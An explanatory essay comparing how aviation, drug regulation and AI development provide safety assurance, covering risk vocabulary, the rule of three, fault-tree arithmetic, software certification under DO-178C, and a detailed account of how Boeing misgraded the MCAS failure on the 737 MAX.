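# Safety assurance in aerospace, pharmaceuticals and AI: what each could learn from the others

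## What safety assurance is, and two ways of providing it

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. The term also refers to the resulting evidence and argument that justify confidence in the product. Aircraft makers do this work before an airliner carries passengers, and drug companies do it before a medicine goes on sale. In both industries, a government regulator examines the evidence and decides whether to approve the product for the market. Developers of artificial intelligence now face a similar task, with much less settled practice to draw on.

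Aviation and medicine provide safety assurance differently, largely because their products differ. An aircraft maker knows every part of its machine and can write down in advance what each part must do. A drug company cannot describe the bodies its product will enter in that way, so it gives the drug to a sample of people and records what happens. An AI system resembles both. People write its code and choose its training data, but most of its behaviour emerges from training without anyone specifying it line by line.

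### Harm, hazard and tolerable risk

Much of the vocabulary of safety assurance comes from international standards, and the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adapts it for software built with machine learning. Harm means injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so it covers both rare, severe harms such as reactor meltdowns and more common, less severe ones such as everyday car crashes. A hazard is a condition of a system in its surroundings that could lead to harm, such as an open catalyst valve on a chemical reactor that is already too hot. Safety engineers spend most of their effort on hazards because they can find them in a design before anyone is harmed.

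Tolerable risk is the level of risk that a society accepts in a given context. The committee counts a system as safe when its risk falls below that level, so a safe system can still carry some risk. For example, a society may accept more risk from an aircraft in military service than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers, and the Wright brothers accepted far more than either. No calculation can settle what level is tolerable, so the committee wants engineers, companies, regulators and the public to decide it together.

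In medicine, the acceptable level of risk depends on the benefit. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for the US market, explains in *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) that it accepts less risk, and generally less uncertainty about risk, as a drug's demonstrated benefits shrink. For example, a dying patient with no other treatment may reasonably take a drug that no doctor would prescribe for a headache.

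### Being safe and having grounds to believe it

Safety assurance concerns the grounds for believing that a system is safe. A system can be safe without anyone being able to show it, and a dangerous one can run for years without an accident. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Both the scope and the lifetime limit what a given piece of evidence can support. Tests of a system in one use give little support to a claim about another, and evidence from launch day loses value as the system or its surroundings change.

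Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, likewise separate building a dependable system from justifying confidence in it. A careful team may build a sound system but keep too few records to convince an outsider, and a product with extensive test results may still have a flaw that no test touched.

Confidence also comes in degrees. The software engineer Mary Shaw argues that her field should stop treating correctness as the goal and ask how confident its members are that a system is fit for its purpose. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, proposes recording each claim about a system with four entries: the property, its value, how credible that value is, and where it came from. One of her examples concerns response time. The requirement is 10 milliseconds or less, 90% of the time. A benchmark gives 8 milliseconds, give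 or take 2, with high credibility, and observation in use gives 9, give or take 5, with low credibility. Her record keeps all of these side by side, where a single mark of "pass" would hide the spread. (Engineers call a structured argument that ties such evidence to an overall claim of safety a safety case.)

### Specification and sampling

Specification-based assurance means stating what a system must do and showing that its design and construction do it. Engineers often call this deterministic engineering. Sampling-based assurance means accepting that outcomes vary, measuring them in a sample and managing the risk that remains. The aircraft and drug industries use both methods, though each relies mainly on one for its hardest problem. Aircraft rules set their targets as probabilities, and drug factories work to tight specifications for what each tablet contains. Krueger and Szajnfarber,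 who map how the two industries control risk, place inspection of the drug factory at the approval stage.

The specification method usually follows the V-model. A team writes requirements for the whole system, then breaks them into requirements for subsystems and components, checking at each step that meeting the lower-level requirements would satisfy the higher-level ones. The team then builds the components and tests them, first individually, then in assemblies, then as a whole system. Alongside this, safety engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and give every subsystem a share of the permitted risk. If a subsystem would exceed its share, they may add a backup.

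This method can estimate the rate of failures that nobody has yet seen. If two independent flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, an engineer can calculate that both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation holds only if the failures are independent. If both computers run the same faulty program, one fault disables both. Such a common-cause failure can make the true rate thousands of times higher than the calculated one.

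Another weak point of the method is the specification itself. Shaw retells a case that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described in 1986. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required, after any fault, to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The system engineers meant the reactor's temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean the software's own settings, including the position of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve. The valve stayed open and the reactor overheated, even though the program met the requirement as the programmers understood it.

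A safety check can cover the wrong thing. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The company had validated its latest code release months earlier, and treated the new file as data rather than code.

Sampling does not require a complete description. FDA guidance sets out a cycle that runs for as long as a drug is on sale: assess the balance of benefit and risk, devise ways to reduce the risk while keeping the benefit, find out whether they work, and adjust. For drugs taken long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening, the agency has generally recommended that 1,500 people take the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. It expects some risks to emerge only after approval, when tens of thousands or even millions of patients use the drug.

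Machine learning fits neither pattern well. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a model to reduce a measured error, and the National Academies committee notes that established methods for guarding against software faults are generally incompatible with technology that is not built from a specification. It compares an error rate of 5% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, which counts as excellent, with critical subsystems in conventional engineering, which may have to fail less than once in a billion. Better models narrow this gap of more than seven powers of ten, but the committee considers it essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. It concludes that the rest of the system must allow for a component that is often uncertain and sometimes wrong.

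Shaw adds that detecting and repairing a problem sometimes costs less than preventing it. That seems right for a garbled invoice or a mild rash, but relying on detection and repair is a poor policy where the first failure kills hundreds of people. The choice between the methods therefore depends a good deal on how severe the failures are.

### Three risk profiles

Airliner accidents are rare and visible, and a single one can kill many people. The International Air Transport Association, a trade body for airlines, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights during 2025, with 394 deaths on board (IATA, 2026). Air India flight 171, with 241 deaths, and PSA Airlines flight 5342, with 64, accounted for more than 77% of the total. In 2024 there were seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths. Annual deaths vary this much because they depend on which few aircraft crash and how many people are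 in them.

Every such crash leaves wreckage and identifiable victims and sets off a formal investigation, but that does not guarantee that anyone learns from it. By IATA's analysis, states completed only 63% of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 in line with their treaty obligations.

Drug harms are frequent, mostly small, and hard to tell apart from ordinary illness. If a drug causes serious liver injury in one patient in 2,000 and two million people take it, it will injure about a thousand of them, spread among so many doctors that most will see one case or none. Other patients will develop liver trouble for unrelated reasons, and an individual case may not show whether the drug caused it. A trial that gave the drug to 1,500 people would be a weak safeguard, because it would have about a 47% chance of including no liver injuries from the drug.

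AI harms cover a much wider range, from daily errors to possible catastrophe. The daily errors include wrong answers, misread scans and faulty code. Shaw uses Leslie Valiant's phrase "probably approximately correct" to describe what generative models produce, and so many people use these models that even a small error rate yields a great many errors. These resemble drug harms, since most are minor and many go unnoticed. A catastrophe could happen if a model helped someone build a weapon capable of mass killing, or if a system acted on a large scale outside its operators' control. This is tail risk, meaning risk from events that are rare but so large that they dominate the expected harm. Nobody can estimate its rate from past AI catastrophes, because none have happened.

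Unlike patients, copies of an AI model are identical, so a weakness in one is present in all of them.

### What a clean record can show

Often the only evidence about a feared event is that it has not happened yet. A simple piece of statistics, the rule of three, shows how much that is worth. Suppose that each trial carries the same unknown probability p of failure, where a trial may be a patient, a flight or a question put to a model. The chance that one trial passes without failure is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)^n. To find how large p could be before a clean run becomes implausible, set that chance at 5%:

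(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

The value 3/n is the approximate upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate after n trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, such a run would occur less than one time in twenty. The approximation works well once n exceeds 30.

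Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule to their fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. At this level of confidence, a hundred operations without a death rule out only a death rate above 3%. If none of the 1,500 people in a drug trial shows a particular harm, the upper bound on its rate is one in 500. If the harm takes a year of use to appear, only the 100 people who stayed on the drug that long count, and the bound rises to 3%. By the same rule, showing by trials alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion trials takes three billion trials without a failure.

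The bound is an upper limit and can be far above the true rate. Drug-safety staff also use the rule to assign a frequency to reactions that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the resulting figures can make some reactions look more common than they are.

The rule depends on two assumptions. The first is that the trials are independent, so that each one is a fresh chance for the failure to appear. A thousand runs of a program on the same input count as one trial, and a thousand near-copies of one question to a chatbot may not count as many more.

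The trials must also resemble use. A drug trial that leaves out the elderly can support only weak claims about them, so the FDA treats the breadth of the population studied as part of the quality of the evidence. This requirement is harder to meet for learned software. The National Academies committee warns that no one can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and that coverage is hard even to define when a model will respond on almost any topic.

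Attackers deliberately violate the assumption. A change too small for people to see can make AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, label a school bus as an ostrich. Random testing would almost never find such an image, but an attacker searches for one, so the failure rate in ordinary testing can't be used to predict the rate under attack.

### Questions for comparing cases

The same five questions apply to an airliner, a drug or an AI model. The first is what the regulator approves, which may be an aircraft type, a drug for one stated use, or a particular version of a model. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) begins its list of questions with "What is the system?", and the answer is not obvious for a model that its developer keeps updating and that other companies build into their products. The second is what counts as evidence, and how much of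 it comes from analysis, trials or past use. The third is whether the regulator's own staff or people employed by the maker decide that the evidence is enough. The fourth is what happens after release, when the product is used in conditions that no test included, and who has the power to withdraw it. The fifth is how large the worst failure could be, compared with the largest one anyone has been able to observe.

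## Certifying an airliner's flight controls to one failure in a billion hours

In a fly-by-wire airliner, such as the Airbus A320 or the Boeing 777, computers move the surfaces on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. Sensors measure how the pilot moves a stick or column, and the computers work out how far each surface should move and send commands to its hydraulic actuators. If all the computers stopped at once, the pilots would have almost no control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, requires the maker to show that such a failure is "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

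The FAA certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that hazards lie in a program's surroundings, so nobody can judge its safety without knowing which aircraft it will fly in and what it will do there. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, from describing the environment to finishing the safety case. A new fly-by-wire system would go through them roughly as follows.

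### Finding and grading the hazards

Engineers begin with the environment, meaning the aircraft's aerodynamics and structure, the weather, the crew, the other systems on board, and the sensors and the ways they can fail. The FAA's guidance on assessing aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), lists some probabilities that manufacturers may use without further proof. The listed probability is one in 100,000 flight hours for a gust at the limit of what the structure must withstand, and one in four million flights for a lavatory fire.

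The system requirements come next and state what the controls must do, but not how. For example, an autopilot in altitude-hold mode must keep the aircraft within a set range of its altitude. The law adds further requirements, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised. The aircraft must remain controllable after any single failure in the flight controls, after a control surface jams in any position it normally takes, and after all the engines stop. The system must also alert the crew when it drops into a mode that changes how the aircraft handles.

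In the hazard analysis, engineers then take each function in turn and ask what would happen if the aircraft lost it, if it worked wrongly, or if it acted without a command. For pitch control, which raises and lowers the nose, the list would include a total loss of control, a nose-down movement that no pilot commanded, and a sluggish response. The team grades each failure condition by severity, and the grade determines how often the condition is allowed to occur.

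| Grade | Typical effect | Allowed frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or death or serious injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
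| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The grade often depends on what the pilots would do. The FAA considers it infeasible to put numbers on pilots' errors, so its guidance lets the maker assume that the crew respond correctly if they can recognise the failure and the response would not overload them. Makers have to check this with pilots and human-factors specialists, and sometimes in a simulator, but it remains a judgement. If that judgement is wrong, a catastrophic condition could be graded as major, which would relax the required reliability by a factor of 10,000.

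The grades lead to safety requirements. Under Rule 25.1309, the general US rule on aircraft systems, every catastrophic condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. With narrow exceptions, the second requirement applies however unlikely the single failure is. Engineers then validate the requirements, checking that together they deal with every hazard. This can take several rounds because a remedy may create a new hazard. If the team adds a fire-suppression system to the electronics bay, for example, it must then consider what happens when that system fails.

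### Where the billion comes from

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. By the FAA's account, the British regulator of the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. It decided that Concorde's systems should do no worse:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ severe accidents per flight hour from all system failures together

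Adding up every hazard on the aircraft to check this total proved onerous. The regulator therefore assumed that an airliner has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition

None of these inputs was measured on the aircraft under review. The accident rate described the airliners of the time, the 10% was a rough estimate, and the hundred was a convenient assumption. If an aircraft had a thousand catastrophic conditions, each just within its limit, its systems alone could cause accidents at the full 1960s rate. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers since. European regulators plan to use the same limit for some electric air taxis, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*.

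Under FAA guidance, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The FAA also accepts a result up to three times higher as "on the order of" the limit, because data on component failures are rarely precise enough for a finer distinction.

The 2024 revision of the rule deals with a weakness in the averaging. Some failures are latent, meaning that nothing reveals them when they happen. Suppose that a backup part fails silently at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. By the end of that interval, the chance that it has already failed is about 4 in 1,000. If the main part fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the chance of losing both is

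4 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁷ = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is within the limit of 10⁻⁹. But on any aircraft whose backup has already failed without the crew knowing, a single further failure would cause a crash. The revised rule therefore adds separate limits for pairs of this kind. The combined probability of the latent failures may not exceed 1 in 1,000, and once one has happened, the chance of a catastrophe may not exceed about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The maker must also show that adding further protection is impractical. In this example, the maker could meet the limit by having mechanics check the part every 250 hours, and that check would become mandatory maintenance.

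### Multiplying small numbers

Analysts usually calculate such probabilities with a fault tree. They put the catastrophic condition at the top and work down to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is a good approximation when the probabilities are small. If all the failures must happen together, they multiply them.

Take a control system with three computer channels, any one of which can fly the aircraft. Each channel fails about once in 10,000 hours. If the channels fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is

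10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

This is a thousand times better than the target, and the maker has reached it with quite ordinary computers. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all three at once, such as a shared power supply or the same programming mistake. These common-cause failures occur at a rate of

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

The independent failures still contribute about 10⁻¹² per hour, which is now negligible. The system fails about once in a million hours, a thousand times more often than the target allows. A fourth channel would not help, because the shared cause would disable it too. Making each channel ten times more reliable would reduce the rate only to 10⁻⁷ per hour, if the shared proportion stayed at 1%.

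To meet the target with these channels, the maker would have to keep the proportion of shared failures below one in 100,000. Measuring so small a proportion directly is impractical. At one failure per 10,000 hours, collecting 100,000 failures would take a billion channel-hours, and engineers would expect only one of those failures to be shared.

Makers therefore look for shared causes in the design. If a maker cannot show that failures are independent of each other, the FAA counts them as a single failure, and the rule does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. The FAA's list of possible shared causes includes fire, leaking fluid, loss of cooling, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in requirements, design or maintenance. In one analysis, makers go through the aircraft zone by zone to find equipment that sits too close together. In another, they trace everything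 that an outside event, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, could damage. In a third, they check whether supposedly separate channels share a specification, a manufacturer or a maintenance procedure.

Designers respond by running the channels' cables and hydraulic lines along different routes and using more than one make of processor. For the A320, Airbus used two types of flight-control computer from different suppliers, with separately written software. It is harder to judge how much protection separate software gives, because programs fail for different reasons from wires and valves.

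### Writing software for which no one can state a failure rate

Once the safety requirements are stable, engineers write the system specification, which describes how the controls will work. Programmers then implement it, and a verification team checks that the result meets the requirements.

Hardware wears out, and engineers can estimate its failure rate from parts already in use. Software faults are there from the start and cause failures when particular inputs arrive. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, does not estimate how often this will happen. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods of prediction "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The FAA accepts the standard as a way of limiting mistakes during development. Strictly speaking, then, the 10⁻⁹ in a fault tree covers only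 the hardware, while the software is assigned a level of rigour for its development.

DO-178C has five levels, which correspond to the grades of severity. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is level A, and its developers must meet 71 objectives. Level B has 69 objectives, level C has 62 and level D has 26. Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none. The objectives cover plans, reviews, records and tests. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and each piece of code back to a requirement. At level A, someone other than the author must carry out 30 of the checks.

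Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests run. For level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. For level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. For level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself, which is called modified condition/decision coverage.

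For example, suppose that a program may raise the panels that slow an aircraft on the runway if its weight is on the wheels and the wheels are turning, or if the pilot has selected an override. One test could run the statement that raises the panels, and two could make the decision come out both ways. Four are enough for level A:

| Weight on wheels | Wheels turning | Override | Panels may rise |
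|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the weight on the wheels, so they show that this condition matters. The first and third rows do the same for the turning wheels, and the last two for the override. Testing every combination would take eight tests here and over a million for a decision with twenty conditions, for which this method needs as few as 21.

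These tests are good at finding code that does not meet its requirement or serves no requirement, but poor at finding a mistaken requirement, because they are based on the same requirements as the code. For example, the rule about turning wheels may be wrong if the aircraft can land on a wet runway with its wheels sliding, but all four tests will still pass. The method also depends on code that a person can read line by line, which is one reason it is so hard to apply to neural networks.

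### Three billion hours without a failure

DO-178C gives no failure rate, and measuring one this low would take decades of flying by the whole industry. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure. If the 38.7 million flights that IATA counted in 2025 averaged two and a half hours, the industry flew about 97 million hours that year and would need about 31 years to fly three billion.

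In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system against a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. If the system just met this target, a single copy would run for over 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. They note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

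They also looked at reliability growth models, which use the rate at which bugs appear during testing to predict how reliable a program will become. In one of the six programs they examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a curve to this improvement and made the generous assumption that it would continue. The program would then reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last bug would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Faster testing helps only where a system handles few inputs. Even with one input a minute and tests running at a thousand times normal speed, the last bug would take between 19 and 66 years to appear, and a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second.

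Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from the probability of future failure. Suppose that someone starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for T hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours without one is then

T ÷ (T + t)

If t equals T, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of getting through the next thousand. Showing an even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer could start out more optimistic, but the grounds for that optimism would have to come from somewhere other than the test. They wrote that requirements for the most critical software were often near or beyond the limit of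 the state of the art, and that developers did not usually supply the rigorous demonstration that a numerical target calls for.

Testing can still support weaker claims. A year of continuous running without a failure supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 hours, which is useful for many products. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that very high confidence requires both tests and a thorough understanding of a system's internal design.

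### Programs that fail together

Another way to reach 10⁻⁹ would be to multiply failure probabilities, as with the hardware channels. Several teams would write the same program separately, and the aircraft would follow the majority. This would work only if the programs failed independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. They gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, who wrote 27 programs without working together. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

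Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on about 130 of the million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with far more than the usual level of confidence.

A likely reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, that each program fails on a tenth of those, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000. This can happen even if the programmers didn't copy from each other or learn the same bad habits, because the same part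 of the problem is hard for everyone.

Defenders of the method objected to the use of students and argued that professionals following a stricter process would share fewer mistakes. That may well be true, and a majority vote among the student programs did fail less often than a typical program alone, so separate software is worth having. But the experiment undermines multiplying the channels' failure rates together, because with the three channels described earlier, one shared failure in 100,000 is enough to use up the whole allowance. Better experiments cannot settle the matter either, because Butler and Finelli argue that showing independence at such low failure rates would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

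### What explains the good record

The final step is the safety case, which for the flight controls will rely on fault trees that assume failures are independent, though nobody has measured whether they are, and on software whose failure rate nobody knows. Yet airliners are extremely safe. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, which is about one per 4.8 million flights, or one per 12 million hours if flights averaged two and a half hours.

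The systems on board appear to do better than the rules require. If every airliner had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, system failures alone would cause about ten crashes in a year of 97 million flight hours. There were eight fatal accidents from all causes, and most accidents have causes other than system failures. The FAA states that its numbers are not accident-rate goals and that it has left them unchanged because the results in service have been acceptable. The safety record is therefore part of the justification for the target and is not explained by it.

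Engineers tend to credit disciplined work and sound architecture for airliners' safety record. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step that checks the system against its safety requirements. They describe the methods as quite elementary but slow and expensive, mainly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. The failures have come from requirements that did not deal with the hazards, as with the MCAS software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. On this view, the industry has largely learned to build what it specifies, and backups and separation limit the damage from the remaining errors. The evidence for this is strong for code, but it does not explain how manufacturers usually get the requirements right.

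In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer accepts that airliners are as safe as the figures indicate, but denies that tests and calculations could have established this in advance. In his account, the safety comes from stable designs and long experience. Makers change airliners slowly, and each new type keeps most of the architecture of earlier ones, which have flown many millions of hours. Investigators have traced the crashes of those earlier types to causes that the makers then removed. Engineers can predict the reliability of a new airliner because it closely resembles the old ones. Downer warns against assuming that the same paperwork would give the same assurance for nuclear reactors, which are few and varied and have little comparable experience.

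The FAA accepts service experience with similar systems as evidence, in some cases even for catastrophic conditions. Aviation Daily's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024) reports that the FAA's 2024 rule revision addresses four recommendations from three accident investigations. One recommendation asked for a reliable backup for the mechanism that moves the rudder, and another concerned parts that wear out. The oldest dates from 1999, so lessons from accidents can take 25 years to reach the rules.

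Concorde, a radical design that flew little, also fits. It had one fatal crash in roughly 90,000 flights, after a burst tyre damaged a fuel tank. At the 2025 rate of fatal accidents, that many flights would have about a 2% chance of including one. A single crash is weak evidence, and Concorde belonged to an earlier, more dangerous period, but regulators first worked out these targets for Concorde, and its safety record was not outstanding.

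Fly-by-wire is a harder case for Downer's argument, since it was a large change and the industry's safety record kept improving. But three A320s had fatal crashes in the type's first four years of service. Investigators mainly blamed the crews' actions and found no sign that the computers had failed in the way the fault trees describe. In the last of the three, near Strasbourg in 1992, they thought the pilots had probably entered a descent angle while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the number as a rate of descent. Airbus later changed the display to make the two easier to tell apart.

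Both explanations seem to be needed. Disciplined verification gives good reason to believe that the software meets its requirements, while much of the knowledge of what those requirements should be comes from experience. When a design departs from its predecessors, that experience provides weaker support, even if the verification is equally thorough. The FAA's guidance partly allows for this by requiring a maker that relies on similarity to identify the differences between the new system and the old one, and to explain why the old one's service history still applies.

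## The Boeing 737 MAX: a certified aircraft with a misjudged hazard

In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8, the newest version of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. Two of these aircraft crashed within about two years, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down repeatedly because a single sensor gave it false readings. Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated wrongly and graded the failure as less than catastrophic, and much of the later safety work depended on that grade.

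### Larger engines on an old airframe

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, explains why this was awkward. Boeing designed the 737 to sit low, at a time when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage in by hand. The engines of the previous version, the 737 NG, cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing had to mount the new ones further forward and higher up.

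This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. Near that point, engine thrust tended to pitch the MAX up further. In a steep turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, when the resistance should have changed smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software called MCAS. When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose.

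Boeing had already used a system of the same name on a US Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the column. The MAX also has two sensors, one on each side of the nose, but its MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. Pulling back did not stop MCAS, which could activate again after the pilot had countered it. If the sensor in use was stuck at a high reading, MCAS would keep lowering the nose until the pilots cut electric power to the stabiliser.

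### Grading the failure

Boeing's engineers graded an unwanted activation of MCAS as major in ordinary flight and as hazardous in the rarer conditions for which they had first designed the system, such as steep turns at high speed. Neither grade required them to guard against a single failure, so they could rely on one sensor. A grade of catastrophic would have ruled that out, however reliable the sensor was.

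The hazardous grade allows a frequency of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Boeing assumed that an aircraft spends only a thousandth of its time in those rarer conditions and counted this towards the limit. A fault that occurred once in 10,000 hours would then have been acceptable in those conditions:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators objected to this step in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The figure of a thousandth comes from guidance on choosing flight tests, and they did not think the FAA had meant it for calculating the risk of system failures.

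The grades also relied on the pilots. Boeing expected an unwanted activation to look like a runaway stabiliser, a familiar emergency in which the electric motor keeps turning and the crew follow a set procedure to stop it. It assumed that they would respond within four seconds, one to notice the fault and three to act. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

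4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The three-second part dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies that supported the guidance. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events that the pilots expected.

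Boeing had contrary evidence of its own. In a simulator session in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic", because it was impossible to stop the aircraft from overspeeding. From 2015 onwards, Boeing noted this in its internal documents, next to a typical reaction time of about four seconds. But the typical reaction time is the wrong basis for grading a failure, because thousands of crews will fly the aircraft and some will react slowly.

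In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near the stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The original version would have finished moving the stabiliser in a little over two seconds, before the pilot was assumed to react, but the new one could keep moving it for more than nine. A pilot who reacted as slowly as the one in the simulator would face the full 2.5 degrees. The original version also activated only under high g-force, as in a tight turn, but the new one could activate in ordinary flight, so the assumption about rare conditions no longer applied.

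Boeing did not update the safety assessment for this change because its engineers considered high speed the critical case. They also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, assuming the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. For sensor failures, they had analysed only a worst case, in which one sensor was lost and the other gave false readings. They had already rated that combination as catastrophic, so they did not revise the analysis when they added MCAS, and they never examined the apparently milder case of one sensor giving false readings.

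A false reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggers warnings that the pilots' speed and altitude readings disagree. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had examined how these alerts together might affect the pilots. Boeing had in effect assumed that the fault would occur on its own and that the crew would be attentive.

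The rules for modified aircraft made the omission easier. For a new version of an approved type, the FAA reviews the changed parts and the parts they affect. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the 737 NG, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review. The rule did not cover unchanged parts that could affect the changed ones.

### What the FAA knew

Boeing says it did not hide MCAS. It told the committee that its staff had repeatedly mentioned the system to regulators, described it as new, and told them it now worked at low speeds. FAA staff also saw the expanded version operate during certification flights.

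But Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing function called speed trim. In 2013 a group of employees agreed to describe it that way outside the company, because stressing that it was new could bring "greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's main goals was to let pilots of the earlier 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training.

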